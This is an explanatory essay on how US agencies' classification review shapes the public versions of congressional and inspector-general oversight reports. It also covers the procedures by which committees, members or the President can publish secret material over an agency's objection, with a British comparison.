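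Members can attach their own views to a committee report, and the agencies review those too. Five Democrats wrote a joint statement for the fifth volume. *Additional Views of Senators Heinrich, Feinstein, Wyden, Harris, and Bennet* ends with a section called "Significant Ongoing Concerns". The public version keeps only that section's opening paragraph and one-sentence conclusion. In the opening paragraph, the senators warn that Russia was "actively interfering again", this time in the 2020 election. The election was less than three months away, so details released after it would have come too late for voters.

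Wyden also wrote separately about "needless" redactions, accusing the executive branch of a "double standard" because it kept much about the interference secret despite its "wholesale" release of material that might cast doubt on the Russia investigations, according to Talking Points Memo's *Intel Committee’s 1,000 Page Russia Report Ends With Dueling GOP And Dem*. Republicans had complained about redactions too. Mike Conaway, who led the House's Russia investigation, was "extremely disappointed with the overzealous redactions" to its report, according to The Washington Times (2018).

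The five Democrats commented on the text they could not publish, writing that they knew of no redacted text that made the conduct of Trump or his associates less concerning. This is a rough form of redaction statement, an overseer's public note on whether the removed material matters to its conclusions. It helps readers, who would otherwise have to guess whether the hidden evidence supports or weakens those conclusions. But six Republicans on the same committee wrote that there had been "no collusion", so readers still have to decide which group of senators to trust.

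### Choosing what to lose

**Accepting the cut** gets the report out soonest, and the committee can print a protest, as it did in 2006. But readers may be left with a conclusion they can't check.

The agencies may agree to let a passage be paraphrased in vaguer terms. In the public report of the September 11 inquiry, square brackets mark text that the agencies rewrote before release. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, read one such passage aloud in the Senate in 2004. It refers to "specific sources of foreign support" for some of the hijackers and criticises the agencies for a gap in their coverage of the subject. The passage names no country, but Graham said it was Saudi Arabia. The brackets show readers that the wording has changed, whereas an unmarked paraphrase can hide that anything is missing.

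Pseudonyms let readers follow one person through a report without learning who it is. The CIA supplied them for the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report on the agency's detention and torture of terrorism suspects, and then wanted to black them out, according to The Intercept (2014). On 1 August the executive branch returned the report's 480-page summary with 15% of the text blacked out. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, refused to publish it because the cuts would "eliminate or obscure key facts that support the report's findings and conclusions", according to the Federation of American Scientists. Senator Carl Levin said some of the cuts covered information that was already public, according to The Nation's *Senators to Obama*. CIA spokesman Ryan Trapani argued that adversaries could combine a pseudonym with dates, locations and other details to identify an officer, who might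 then face threats or violence. By late October the agencies had restored "a fair amount", a committee staff member said, but the pseudonyms were still in dispute and each side blamed the other for the delay. The committee published the summary in December.

The agencies have a good case that combined details can identify a person. A report might mention an unnamed officer at a particular CIA station, who could be any of sixty people. If it adds that the officer arrived in March, perhaps eight are left. If it also says the officer had previously worked in Yemen, a foreign intelligence service with old visa records may be able to find the name. The same method can expose a source. Adversaries also collect official papers. Bond told the Senate in 2006 that prosecutors in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing case had handed over a list of 260 names, which later turned up in al-Qaeda material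 seized in Africa.

But if the danger comes from a combination of details, cutting any one of them may remove it. Cutting the month of arrival might protect the officer as well as cutting the pseudonym would, and would do much less damage to the report. Readers would lose some precision without the month, but they need the pseudonym to tell whether the officer who ignored one warning also ignored the next. The reviewers are in the best position to judge the danger, but they have no particular reason to prefer the cut that preserves the finding. A committee can accept that the danger is real and still ask to choose between the safe versions.

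The fourth volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's Russia report came out in April 2020 after a delay for review, with much of it still blacked out, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Later that year, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released related information. The committee says it then asked them to reconsider parts of the volume and was able to publish more. Waiting worked only because the executive branch had already decided to release something on the subject.

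Negotiation has not gotten everything published. Five years after its last volume came out, the Senate report still had "walls of redactions", according to the Washington Examiner's *The key Russiagate records that are still classified or heavily redacted*. The executive can also release more than an overseer wants. In July 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released a report by House Republicans on the same Russian interference. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, called the release "desperate and irresponsible" and said it endangered highly sensitive sources and methods, according to the Falls Church News-Press' *Sen. Warner Blasts DNI Gabbard’s Report* (2025).

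### What the percentages leave out

Senators, agencies and reporters often quote the share of a report that is blacked out, probably because it is the easiest thing to count, but their figures differ. For the 2004 report at release, Relyea collected press estimates ranging from about 15% to 20%. The CIA had first asked to black out "nearly half", "about half" or "more than half" of the report, depending on who was describing the request.

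How far the redacted share falls also depends on how much the agency first asks to cut. J. William Leonard, who oversaw the classification system under President George W. Bush, wrote that the CIA would start with "the most ridiculous position" and settle for one that was "simply outrageous", according to The Intercept. Leonard was not a neutral witness, as he had often fought the CIA over declassification. But if he was right, an agency that wants to keep 16% of a report secret would benefit from first asking to cut half. The committee could then announce that it had reversed about two-thirds of the cuts, even though the agency had kept secret everything it wanted to.

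A low percentage can also hide an important loss. The three disputed pages on the Prague meeting were about 2% of a 151-page report. But in 2004, the percentage may have made the CIA look stricter than it was, if the count included the sections the committee had held back.

It would be better to ask, for each finding, whether the public can see enough evidence to check it. On the day the 2004 report was published, readers could not see enough to check its conclusion about Powell's speech, however much text the committee had recovered elsewhere. Committee staff can judge this well because they have read the hidden text. Before negotiations start, they could list the few facts each finding depends on, so that they can give up other details first.

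## Publishing an inspector general's report from inside the department

A Senate committee that dislikes the CIA's cuts can hold up a nominee or write a law the agency won't like. An inspector general can do neither, and works in the same department as the officials who mark the draft. Inspectors general reach their own conclusions, but they are usually derivative classifiers, so other people in the department decide which of the facts behind those conclusions are secret. At the Justice Department, FBI officials mark reports about the FBI. (Officials call an inspector general's office an OIG: DOJ OIG at the Justice Department, DoD OIG at the Pentagon.)

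### The duty to publish

The current version of the Inspector General Act of 1978 requires inspectors general to send any document recommending corrective action to the head of the department, the relevant committees of Congress and any outsider who asked for the work. They must also post it online within three days of submitting the final version to the department head.

The rule's time limit starts only when the document is final. Officials do their classification review on drafts, so they can hold a draft for a year without breaking the rule.

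The Act also has an exception for protected information. In an older version in the U.S. Code, nothing in the relevant section authorises an inspector general to publish information that another law specifically prohibits disclosing, or that an executive order specifically protects on national security grounds. An inspector general therefore has no duty to publish a passage with a valid secrecy marking, and sometimes this covers a whole document. In June 2025, for example, DoD OIG listed a summary of its reports on foreign influence with a note that "no redacted version is available", though readers could file a Freedom of Information Act request.

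Some department heads can stop an inspector general's work altogether. According to *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities*, a 2009 overview by Congress's audit office, six agency heads had some version of this power under the Act, and the director of the CIA had it under a separate law. Under the U.S. Code, the Defense Secretary can stop an audit or investigation, even before it starts, if it needs access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence or counterintelligence matters, certain criminal investigations, or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security.

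The Energy Secretary has a narrower power. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy*, the Secretary can keep the inspector general from seeing certain nuclear secrets and intelligence, but must explain why in writing within seven days. The inspector general then has 30 days to send Congress a statement about it.

Such powers are defensible, since an audit during a covert operation could expose it. Glenn Fine, then the Justice Department's inspector general, told a House subcommittee in 2008 that the Attorney General could also block the release of a report. He mentioned only one instance, a temporary delay in 1998. Outright prohibition has therefore mattered much less at the department than the ordinary marking of drafts.

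### How the Justice Department's inspector general clears a report

In September 2019 Michael Horowitz, a later Justice Department inspector general, wrote to congressional committees about a report he was finishing. It dealt with the FBI's applications for secret surveillance of a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. His letter, together with Fine's account of how the office argued with reviewers, gives the following procedure:

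1. The office gives the department and the FBI a draft of its factual findings, and they mark what they consider classified.
2. The office challenges markings that it thinks are wrong.
3. The department and the FBI return their final markings.
4. The office prepares the final drafts, with separate public and classified versions if it needs them, and sends them out for accuracy review and comment.

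The following month, Horowitz told the committees that he expected few redactions and no need for two versions, but officials cut footnotes, some of which they later restored.

Sending out the factual findings first has some of the advantages of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's early requests in 2014, but those advantages are smaller here because the reviewers are reading a finished account of events that the FBI knows well.

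The office does not always follow this order. In 2018, when Horowitz finished his draft on the investigation of Hillary Clinton's emails, he asked the department and the FBI for redactions and comments on accuracy at about the same time, according to The Washington Times (2018).

Fine described the arguments over markings at the 2008 hearing on his report about the FBI's role at Guantánamo Bay. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published the main passages of his testimony. He said that classification "is not a precise science." He had sometimes accepted the FBI's word that a fact was classified, and then an FBI employee said the same thing openly a week later. He also said that when the FBI gave the same report to two people, they would mark different amounts of it as classified.

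When one FBI official thinks a passage is safe to print and another doesn't, both may be acting in good faith, but an inspector general can argue that the one who objects ought to be able to explain why. Fine said his office pushed for such explanations to make sure nobody was using secrecy to avoid embarrassment, and that it had been "pretty successful", though he gave no figures.

A 2013 DOJ OIG audit supports his point about inconsistency. The auditors found no sign of widespread misclassification in a sample of documents from fiscal year 2012, but in several of them officials had marked unclassified information as classified. Three parts of the department had also recorded many classification decisions as original when the same information was already classified. The auditors warned that this could lead officials to classify similar information differently across programmes. The department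 accepted all 14 recommendations.

Aftergood (2013) pointed out in *Inspectors General Assess Agency Classification Activity* that an inspector general at the Justice Department has a further problem, because Obama's order makes the Attorney General the final judge of what the order means. Arguably, then, whatever the Attorney General calls properly classified is properly classified by definition. Aftergood's example was a letter to Congress of 22 May 2013, in which Attorney General Eric Holder acknowledged that the United States had killed four of its own citizens in counterterrorism operations and wrote that this had been "properly classified" until then. The press had reported most of the deaths long before. If the Attorney General will defend a marking like that one, the inspector general can still object but is unlikely to win on the law.

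### The delay in the Section 215 reports

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI get court orders for business records in terrorism and espionage investigations. Horowitz's office reviewed how the FBI used it from 2007 to 2009, and wrote a companion report on pen registers and trap-and-trace devices, which record whom a person contacts but not what they say. A later review of Section 215 covered 2012 to 2014.

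| Report | Draft sent for classification review | Classified version to Congress | Public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 215, 2007–2009 | June 2014 | 10 February 2015, with redactions; 21 May 2015, complete | 21 May 2015 |
| Pen registers, 2007–2009 | February 2014 | 28 May 2015 | Short summary, still under review in May 2015 |
| Section 215, 2012–2014 | Date not published | June 2016 | September 2016 |

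The public waited about eleven months for the first of these reports after the office finished its final draft. In February 2015, according to DOJ OIG, the reviewers had still not told the office when they would be done, so it sent Congress a classified version with some information redacted. The reviewers finished between 10 February and 21 May. The congressional committees, which routinely handle secrets, had to wait until May for the complete text.

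The public version of the report came out ten days before Section 215 was due to expire, while Congress was deciding what to do about the law. According to DOJ OIG's summary, the FBI had begun using Section 215 to collect information in bulk, including about people with no connection to any FBI investigation. The Justice Department also did not adopt final rules for handling Americans' information until March 2013, although they were due in September 2006. Both findings were relevant to whether Congress should renew the law, so the timing of publication mattered.

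Horowitz had warned Congress the previous November. In a passage quoted by emptywheel (2014), he wrote that his office had completed both reports months earlier and had briefed Congress on them in secret, but could not release them because the intelligence agencies, "which includes the FBI", had not finished their classification review. The FBI was therefore helping to review a report on itself, though another agency may have caused the delay.

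The pen register report took even longer. emptywheel's *DOJ IG Issues Yet Another Classified Report that Should Be Public* (2015) quotes Horowitz's account of the dates. His office sent out a draft in February 2014 for accuracy and classification reviews. By May, about three months later, it had received the comments on accuracy and made minor corrections. The final results of the classification review came on 30 April 2015, more than fourteen months after the draft went out.

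The later Section 215 report was published only about three months after its classified version was completed, according to DOJ OIG's *A Review of the FBI's Use of Section 215 Orders* (2016). Congress had required the report by law, which may have helped. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier reviewers because officials may have started marking drafts of the later report before June 2016.

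Besides classification review, late access to records caused delay. In February 2015 Horowitz's office was separately reviewing how the FBI used telephone records that the NSA had collected under Section 215. DOJ OIG (2015) reported to the Appropriations committees that the FBI had failed to hand over records for that review on time, and reminded them that the law would soon expire. In August, according to The Intercept, Horowitz told senators that the FBI had just given his investigators redacted records. An agency with control over both the evidence and the finished report can delay either one and make the report miss the debate it was written for.

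### When the subject of the report heads the department

On 15 March 2025 US forces attacked the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Before the attack, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted launch and strike times in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. Another official had added the editor of The Atlantic to the chat by mistake, and the magazine published the messages. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon's acting inspector general, Steven Stebbins, to investigate.

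Hegseth refused to be interviewed or to hand over his phone. He gave Stebbins a written statement in July, and his department provided a partial copy of the chat, without the strike messages, which had been automatically deleted. DoD OIG (2025) had to use The Atlantic's transcript for the rest.

Stebbins could compare Hegseth's message with an email that the head of US Central Command had sent the evening before. The email was marked Secret, and Stebbins concluded that Central Command had classified it correctly. Some details in the two texts matched, and both contained the phrase "We are currently clean on OPSEC" (operational security).

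But Hegseth had original classification authority over the whole department, and only the president could overrule him. He wrote that he had taken "non-specific general details" from the email and had determined, in his "sole discretion", that they were unclassified or safe to declassify. Stebbins agreed that Hegseth had the authority to decide this. NPR's *Pentagon watchdog finds Hegseth risked the safety of U.S. forces* (2025) noted that Stebbins did not determine whether Hegseth had declassified the details by the time he sent them.

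Some evidence suggested that the information had not been declassified. In April 2025 a Central Command official told investigators that it was still classified and that, as far as the official knew, nobody had asked to declassify it. Department rules also call for officials to mark information as declassified before they treat it as unclassified. Stebbins reported this evidence but found that Hegseth had sent "sensitive, nonpublic, operational information" that Hegseth had determined did not require classification. Hegseth's authority over classification therefore affected the finding as well as what the department could redact, since whether he had leaked secrets depended partly on a decision he was entitled to make about his own message.

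Central Command and the department's lawyers both saw the draft report, dated 22 August, before publication. Central Command replied on 8 September and agreed with the only recommendation, which concerned marking each paragraph of classified emails. The lawyers sent an unsigned statement on 24 September, written in consultation with Hegseth's office. They said that another official had set the messages to disappear, that Hegseth had been busy travelling, and that The Atlantic's transcript might be unreliable. They supplied no documents to support this. Stebbins left the statement out of the findings and printed it in full at the back of the report.

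The secrecy markings on the email came from Central Command, whose officers answer to Hegseth. Stebbins's staff copied them as derivative classifiers.

The public version of the report prints Hegseth's Signal message in full but redacts its list of details from the Central Command email. According to the surrounding text, the email gave the same aircraft and launch time for the first strike, so readers can check part of the match. They can't see what Hegseth left out, so they can't tell whether the redacted details support or contradict his defence that he had left out everything sensitive.

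They also fit awkwardly with the department's claim that Hegseth shared nothing classified, because it is hard to see why the blank list is still secret if it contains only what he posted. But it may well contain more, such as targets, and then there is no contradiction.

Congress received the classified report on Tuesday 2 December. On Wednesday the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called it a "TOTAL exoneration", according to CBS News. The public version, released on Thursday, included the finding that Hegseth's actions had created a risk of failed missions and harm to US pilots. Stebbins also found that Hegseth had broken department rules on personal phones and unapproved apps, and that he and his office had broken the law on keeping records. FactCheck.org's *Pentagon Inspector General Report Not ‘Total Exoneration’ for Hegseth* (2025) compared Parnell's claim with the report's text.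 Breaking Defense (2025) observed that both parties said the report supported them. This was possible because Stebbins had criticised the message but accepted Hegseth's authority over classification.

Two days between the classified and public versions is very fast. A magazine had published the main evidence eight months earlier, and Hegseth had insisted that it wasn't classified, so his department could hardly redact it. An inspector general whose only evidence is in the department's secret files would have much less protection against redaction.

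### Disputes in 2026

The most prominent dispute of 2026, at the Department of Homeland Security, concerns access and the power to stop inquiries rather than markings on a draft. In April 2025 the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, asked for a database held by the department's intelligence office, in connection with a criminal investigation. His office later wrote that it could not accept the department's conditions because they would have forced it to reveal details of the investigation.

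The department's general counsel, James Percival, then reminded Cuffari's office that the Secretary could halt its work on security grounds. Senator Tammy Duckworth protested to the Secretary, Kristi Noem, that the power was broad enough for Noem to find a pretext for stopping any investigation. Percival replied that neither he nor Noem had tried to halt one. According to The Hill, he had asked for a list of all investigations so that Noem could judge whether it might ever be appropriate to use the power.

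His argument has some logic, because the Secretary can't protect a sensitive operation from an inquiry she has never heard of. But a complete list would also warn the department's leaders about every investigation into them. Cuffari's office could instead notify the Secretary only when an inquiry needed material in one of the categories the law covers.

On 2 March 2026 Cuffari told Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed the work" of his office. Welch and Blumenthal (2026) quoted him in a letter asking whether the alleged obstruction had affected any inquiry into Noem's advertising contracts. Cuffari listed 11 instances, according to CNN (2026). Noem left office later that month. Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, promised to do everything the law required of him, but the law still allows him to stop an inquiry.

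The president can also replace the inspector general. In 2025, Cheryl Mason, who had been a senior adviser to the Secretary of Veterans Affairs, became that department's inspector general. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) found that inspectors general at cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than the average for the same months of 2020 to 2024. These figures don't establish why they published less, but classification review can only affect reports that have been written.

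### Signs that a review has gone wrong

An inspector general can't see a reviewer's motives, but some things should prompt a challenge:

- A marking contradicts something the agency has already released. The inspector general can keep a file of the agency's testimony, press statements and earlier reports, and put the relevant line in front of the reviewer. It has to be an official release, not a leak.
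- Two reviewers mark the same passage differently. The office can ask each of them for the line in the classification guide that they relied on, and ask the agency to settle on one answer.
- A new objection arrives after the final markings. Sometimes this is legitimate, for example when an edit has created a revealing combination of facts. The office should ask in writing what has changed. If nothing has, it can take the matter to the reviewer's superiors and record the date of the objection in the published report.
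- The agency uses accuracy review to argue its case. If it has documents, the inspector general should correct the text. If it has none, Stebbins's solution works well: leave the findings alone and print the comments.
- Nobody will say when the review will end. Besides complaining to Congress, Horowitz put the dates in the first footnote of the DOJ OIG report on Section 215. This let readers see how long the review had taken, but the complaint did not produce quick results. The public version came out six months after his November warning.
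- The department demands details of an investigation in return for access to records. The inspector general can refuse and report the demand to Congress, as Cuffari did, but the investigators may have to work without the records in the meantime.

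## Publishing over the agency's objection

Horowitz and Cuffari could complain to Congress about an agency, but neither could publish a passage that the agency had declared secret. The rules of each chamber of Congress, however, let its intelligence committee publish classified information after a vote. A President who objects can require the committee to get the full chamber's consent but cannot veto publication. The committees have hardly used this power in fifty years. Secrets that have come out against an agency's wishes have usually done so because a President ordered the release or Congress passed a law.

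### The Senate's procedure

The Senate created its intelligence committee on 19 May 1976 by passing Senate Resolution 400, 72 votes to 22. Senators had disagreed about whether the committee should be able to publish secrets. One Senate committee wrote that power into the draft, another voted 5 to 4 for a version without it, and a compromise restored it, according to Raiford's *To Create a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1976).

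The power is in Section 8 of the resolution. The U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* sets out the steps:

1. Any member of the committee can ask for a vote, and the committee must meet to hold it within five days. A majority has to decide that publication would serve the public interest.
2. If the information is classified, came from the executive branch and is something the executive wants kept secret, the committee must tell the Senate's majority and minority leaders about the vote and consult them.
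3. The committee then notifies the President. It may publish after five days unless the President objects "personally in writing", gives reasons, and certifies that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure.
4. If the President objects, the committee or the two leaders acting jointly may refer the question to the full Senate. They don't have to.
5. The Senate goes into closed session on the fourth day it sits after the chairman reports the matter, and must finish by the ninth. It then votes in public, without debate and without revealing the information. It can order publication, forbid it or leave the decision to the committee.

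None of this declassifies anything. The text officially remains secret, but the committee may publish it anyway.

Under Section 8, the committee may publish once five days have passed without a valid objection, so the executive can't block publication by waiting, as an agency can in an ordinary negotiation. Neither the CIA nor a White House lawyer can object on the President's behalf. If the Senate is in session, the whole procedure could be over in about a month. In 2014, the committee spent eight months getting the summary of its report on CIA detention and torture through classification review.

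By 2014, the full Senate had "apparently never" voted under Section 8, according to *A Closer Look at the Senate's Procedures for Releasing Classified Information*, a post on the congressional law blog Point of Order. It does not seem to have done so since. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) describes a use of the House procedure but none of the Senate's.

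The nearest precedent slightly predates the resolution. In November 1975 the Church Committee, the temporary Senate committee that investigated the agencies, published a report on CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, although President Ford had asked it not to. The Senate had discussed the report in a closed session earlier that day without voting.

### Why the Senate committee has left Section 8 alone

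Some committee members did not know the provision existed. In 2013 Ron Wyden, who had been on the committee for more than a decade, told a reporter that he had never heard of it, according to the Anchorage Daily News. Tom Coburn, a Republican member, hadn't either. Wyden had spent two years trying to start a public debate about the NSA's collection of Americans' telephone records, but the debate began only when Snowden leaked a court order.

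Kate Martin, a civil liberties advocate, told the same newspaper that the provision was useful as a bargaining chip even if nobody invoked it. That may have been true at times, but a committee can't gain much leverage from a power its own members haven't heard of. Martin herself thought that the committee had failed over the previous decade to remind the executive of the power.

The procedure also works poorly for some disputes. In the early 1990s, a Senate committee on prisoners of war and missing soldiers considered using it to release records from the Vietnam War. It decided against this because it would have had to identify the documents in advance and possess them, and might then have needed a full Senate vote. Its members instead asked President George H. W. Bush for an executive order, the Senate passed a resolution supporting them, and Bush agreed. A committee that wants to publish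 its own finished report would meet the possession requirement because it already has the document.

Committee leaders can decline to hold a vote. In July 2003 Bob Graham asked the committee to release parts of the September 11 inquiry's report, including material from the section later known as the "28 pages". Pat Roberts and Jay Rockefeller refused without putting the request to the committee, citing testimony from intelligence officials that release could harm counterterrorism work. The same two leaders would press the CIA hard over Iraq the following summer. Graham had led the inquiry but had since left the committee, so he could not use a member's right to demand a vote. The pages came out with redactions in July 2016, after the intelligence agencies reviewed them.

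The torture report was the committee's best opportunity to publish over the agency's objection. Dianne Feinstein, the chair, wanted the summary published, had a majority behind her and was accusing the CIA of obstruction. In April 2014 the committee voted 11 to 3 to send the summary to the President for declassification. Its staff confirmed that this was not a Section 8 vote, so Feinstein was asking for permission that the Senate's rules did not require.

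Marty Lederman, a law professor, explained this as courtesy between the branches. In his view, Section 8 could turn a negotiation into a confrontation, and the committee was right to ask first what the President objected to. Point of Order's *SSCI’s Approach to Releasing its Classified Report Weakens the Senate’s Prerogatives* answers that the executive had already had the report for sixteen months. It also argues that the procedure encourages compromise, since the Senate's leaders can negotiate a deal before the President hears of the vote, and the President can object to part of a text and allow the rest to be published. The blog's author suspected that Feinstein wanted to spare President Obama a Section 8 vote, which would have made him either defend the cuts over his own signature or allow the summary's release.

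The blog is probably right that the committee gave up a useful threat. But a committee that starts the procedure can lose the Senate vote, and then it can no longer blame the CIA for the secrecy, because the Senate has endorsed it. The House had voted against publication by one of its own committees only four months before the Senate adopted Resolution 400.

### The Pike Committee

Otis Pike, a New York Democrat, led the House's investigation of the intelligence agencies in 1975. That September his committee published classified material about the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, including four words that officials said revealed an American ability to monitor Egyptian communications. President Ford stopped sending the committee secret documents. To regain access, Pike accepted an arrangement that gave the President a say in disputes over release, but he maintained that it did not cover the committee's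 final report.

The committee voted 9 to 4 in January 1976 to publish that report over the executive's objections. On 29 January the full House voted 246 to 124 to hold it back until the President certified that it contained nothing harmful to intelligence work. Pike complained that the House had voted to suppress a document it had not read. Daniel Schorr, a CBS reporter, got a copy and passed it to The Village Voice, which printed much of it in February. The House investigated the leak and never published the report.

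The timing of the vote hurt Pike, because gunmen had murdered the CIA's station chief in Athens five weeks earlier and few members wanted to look careless with secrets. But a committee would face the same difficulty in any such vote. Its members have spent months with the evidence and can see how much a passage matters, while most of their colleagues will know little about it except that the President considers it dangerous. Those colleagues will share the blame if they vote to publish and somebody dies, but hardly anyone will ever know what they suppressed by voting for secrecy.

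The episode also shows why a committee might hesitate even when it is confident it has the votes. Ford could not punish Pike, but he could cut off the documents. An overseer that will need more files from the same agency has a reason to avoid a fight.

### The House rule

The House gave its intelligence committee a power much like the Senate's, now in clause 11(g) of House Rule X. After the committee votes to publish, the President has five days to make the same kind of personal, written objection. If he does, the committee needs the House's consent to publish. The committee does not have to consult the party leaders first. If the House rejects the committee's recommendation, the matter goes back to the committee, according to the Congressional Research Service.

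The length of the five-day period is uncertain. Point of Order's *Marking Time on the Nunes Memo (with update)* (2018) notes that the House by tradition does not count Sundays and that the rule leaves open whether Saturdays count. The committee also chooses when to send the notice that starts the period.

The secrecy oath that House members swear does not prevent publication, because it exempts disclosures that the House authorises or its rules allow. According to the manual of the U.S. House of Representatives, the limits in clause 11(g) apply only to the committee. The House itself can release anything properly put before it in a secret session. The Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate* traces the authority for such sessions to the Constitution, which requires each chamber to publish a journal of its proceedings, except parts that "may in their judgment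 require Secrecy".

### One member acting alone

A member of Congress who can't win a vote can still rely on the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which protects members from being questioned "in any other Place" about what they say in either chamber. In practice, prosecutors cannot charge a senator for reading a secret aloud in a Senate proceeding.

On the night of 29 June 1971, Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, called a meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings. He read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and put the rest into the subcommittee's record. He then arranged for Beacon Press to publish the papers as a book. A grand jury summoned one of his aides, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Gravel v. United States* (1972).

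The Court held that the clause protected Gravel for what he did at the meeting. It also protected the aide for acts that would have been immune if Gravel had done them himself. But it did not cover the deal with Beacon Press, because the Senate did not need a commercial book to do its work. So a senator or aide risks prosecution for giving a publisher a classified finding that a senator may read into the record.

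The clause does not protect members from their own chamber. Under Resolution 400, the Senate's ethics committee must investigate leaks of information that the intelligence committee has decided to keep secret, and can recommend censure, removal from committee or expulsion. A senator who reads out a secret may therefore lose the intelligence committee seat that gave access to it.

These penalties do little to deter a senator who is about to leave office. Mark Udall, a member of the intelligence committee, lost his seat in November 2014, while the committee was still arguing with the White House over the torture summary. Udall said publicly that he was considering reading the report into the record. The committee published the summary in December, so he never had to decide. The White House knew that Udall had little to lose, but nobody can tell how much his threat contributed to the release.

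### When the President orders the release

The President can declassify anything, whatever the agency thinks, which makes this the fastest way past a refusal.

In 2018 a House committee vote and a President's order together led to the release of a four-page memo by Devin Nunes, the Republican chairman of the intelligence committee. The memo accused the FBI of abusing its secret surveillance powers when it investigated Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. On 29 January the committee voted to publish the memo under Rule X, which no committee had successfully used before, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Republican majority also voted against publishing a rebuttal by the committee's Democrats, which the Federation took as a sign of bad faith.

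The FBI objected publicly, saying it had "grave concerns" about facts the memo left out. Trump overruled the bureau and declassified the memo on 2 February.

On 5 February the committee voted to publish the Democrats' rebuttal as well. This time Trump neither declassified the document nor objected to its release in the way the rule requires. His lawyer, Don McGahn, wrote that the memo contained sensitive passages and that the committee should revise it with the Justice Department. He also wrote that he was treating the vote as a request for declassification, because publication by Congress alone would raise constitutional problems.

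The letter had no force under the rule, as Point of Order's *HPSCI Doesn’t Need Don McGahn’s Permission to Release Schiff Memo* (2018) argues. McGahn was not the President and had not certified that the threat outweighed the public interest, so the committee could have published after five days. Instead, it negotiated with the Justice Department, and the rebuttal came out with redactions on 24 February, nineteen days after the committee voted to release it. The earlier memo, which helped Trump, had come out four days after the committee's vote.

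McGahn's constitutional argument relied on a remark in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the President's power to control secrets comes from the Constitution. That case was about an employee's security clearance, and the Supreme Court did not base its decision on the remark. In 1973 the Court had suggested that Congress could set up its own classification procedures. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court has never directly ruled on how far Congress can limit the President's control of secrets. If a President sued to stop a committee from publishing, either side could win, which may be another reason neither has pushed for a ruling.

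The House Republican report that Tulsi Gabbard released in July 2025 had been complete since 2020, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ inquiry into John Brennan intensifies after House sends classified transcripts*. It attacked the agencies' January 2017 assessment that Vladimir Putin had wanted Trump to win the election, and accused John Brennan, the CIA's director at the time, of manipulating the intelligence. The Senate committee's fourth Russia volume, which had support from both parties, had found the same assessment sound. That volume was still heavily redacted when the House report came out.

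In March 2026 the House committee voted to give federal prosecutors classified records about Brennan, including an interview transcript. The Justice Department had asked for them while investigating whether he had lied to Congress. Rabinowitz reported for CNN that the records would not be made public, so readers still can't compare Brennan's account with the report's accusations.

In these cases, release followed the President's interest more closely than the overseer's. The President's interest does not explain every case. Trump was President when House staff finished their report in 2020, and it stayed secret then. Presidents have also released material that did little to help them. The "28 pages" came out under Obama, and President Biden ordered a declassification review of other September 11 records in 2021. But those records, like the assessment that Gabbard attacked, mostly concerned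 what earlier administrations had known and done. An overseer whose report embarrasses the current President's officials is much less likely to get it published this way.

### Waiting for the Prime Minister

In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee cannot publish over the Prime Minister's objection. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, it must send each report to the Prime Minister before publication, and the Prime Minister can remove anything that would harm the agencies' work. The committee must tell readers whether anything has been removed, which American overseers generally do only by choice.

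The committee and the agencies had agreed on the redactions to its report on Russia before the committee sent the text to Boris Johnson on 17 October 2019. Dominic Grieve, the chairman, expected Johnson to clear it within about ten days. The government said such checks often took longer. Parliament dissolved on 6 November for an election, with the report still unpublished.

Johnson cleared the report the day after he won the election. But the committee had ceased to exist with the old Parliament, and the new Parliament had no working committee until July 2020. The report came out on 21 July, nine months after Johnson received it. It criticised the government for not investigating whether Russia had interfered in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Voters did not get to read it before an election that was largely about leaving. The agencies had already removed what they considered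 secret, so it is hard to see what the last months of delay protected.

### Boards outside the agency

Overseers can also ask someone other than the agency or the President to judge whether a passage is really secret. The United States has tried this with three bodies, which differ mainly in what happens after they disagree with an agency.

**The Public Interest Declassification Board** is an advisory body with nine members, five chosen by the President and four by leaders of Congress. When senators asked it to look at the redacted Iraq reports in 2006, it doubted it could act without the White House's permission. Congress changed the law in 2007 so that the Board could take up a committee's request on its own, and in 2010 let individual committee members make requests, according to the U.S. Code's *Public Interest Declassifications* (2023). The Board sends its recommendations to the President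 and to the committee's chairman and senior minority member.

The agency keeps control of its records before and after the Board's review. Its head can refuse to show the Board a record but must explain why in writing. For the most tightly restricted programmes, the explanation goes to the President's National Security Advisor instead of the Board. After a review, according to the U.S. Code, the agency's head may still withhold a record by deciding that "the interest of the agency in the protection" of it outweighs the public's need for access. The law that set up the Board gives no one a way to challenge this in court.

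In 2014 the Federation of American Scientists noted that the Board had never reviewed a disputed redaction for a committee. It suggested that a recommendation from the Board could give the President political cover to overrule the CIA. In 2021, after hearing from members of Congress, the Board did advise Biden to release particular September 11 records, and he signed his order that September. The most useful thing the Board can offer an overseer is a second opinion from people who have read the redacted text and do not work for the agency.

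The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel can overrule an agency, though the agency can then appeal to the President. In fiscal year 2024, the panel released all or part of 79% of the documents it ruled on. President George W. Bush's 2003 classification order let the CIA's director block the panel's decisions about sources and methods unless the President stepped in. President Obama's order removed that power.

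People appeal when they think they have a case, so that figure is not the share of all agency refusals that are wrong. But the panel has no obvious reason to be harsh on the agencies, since its members come from the departments that do the classifying.

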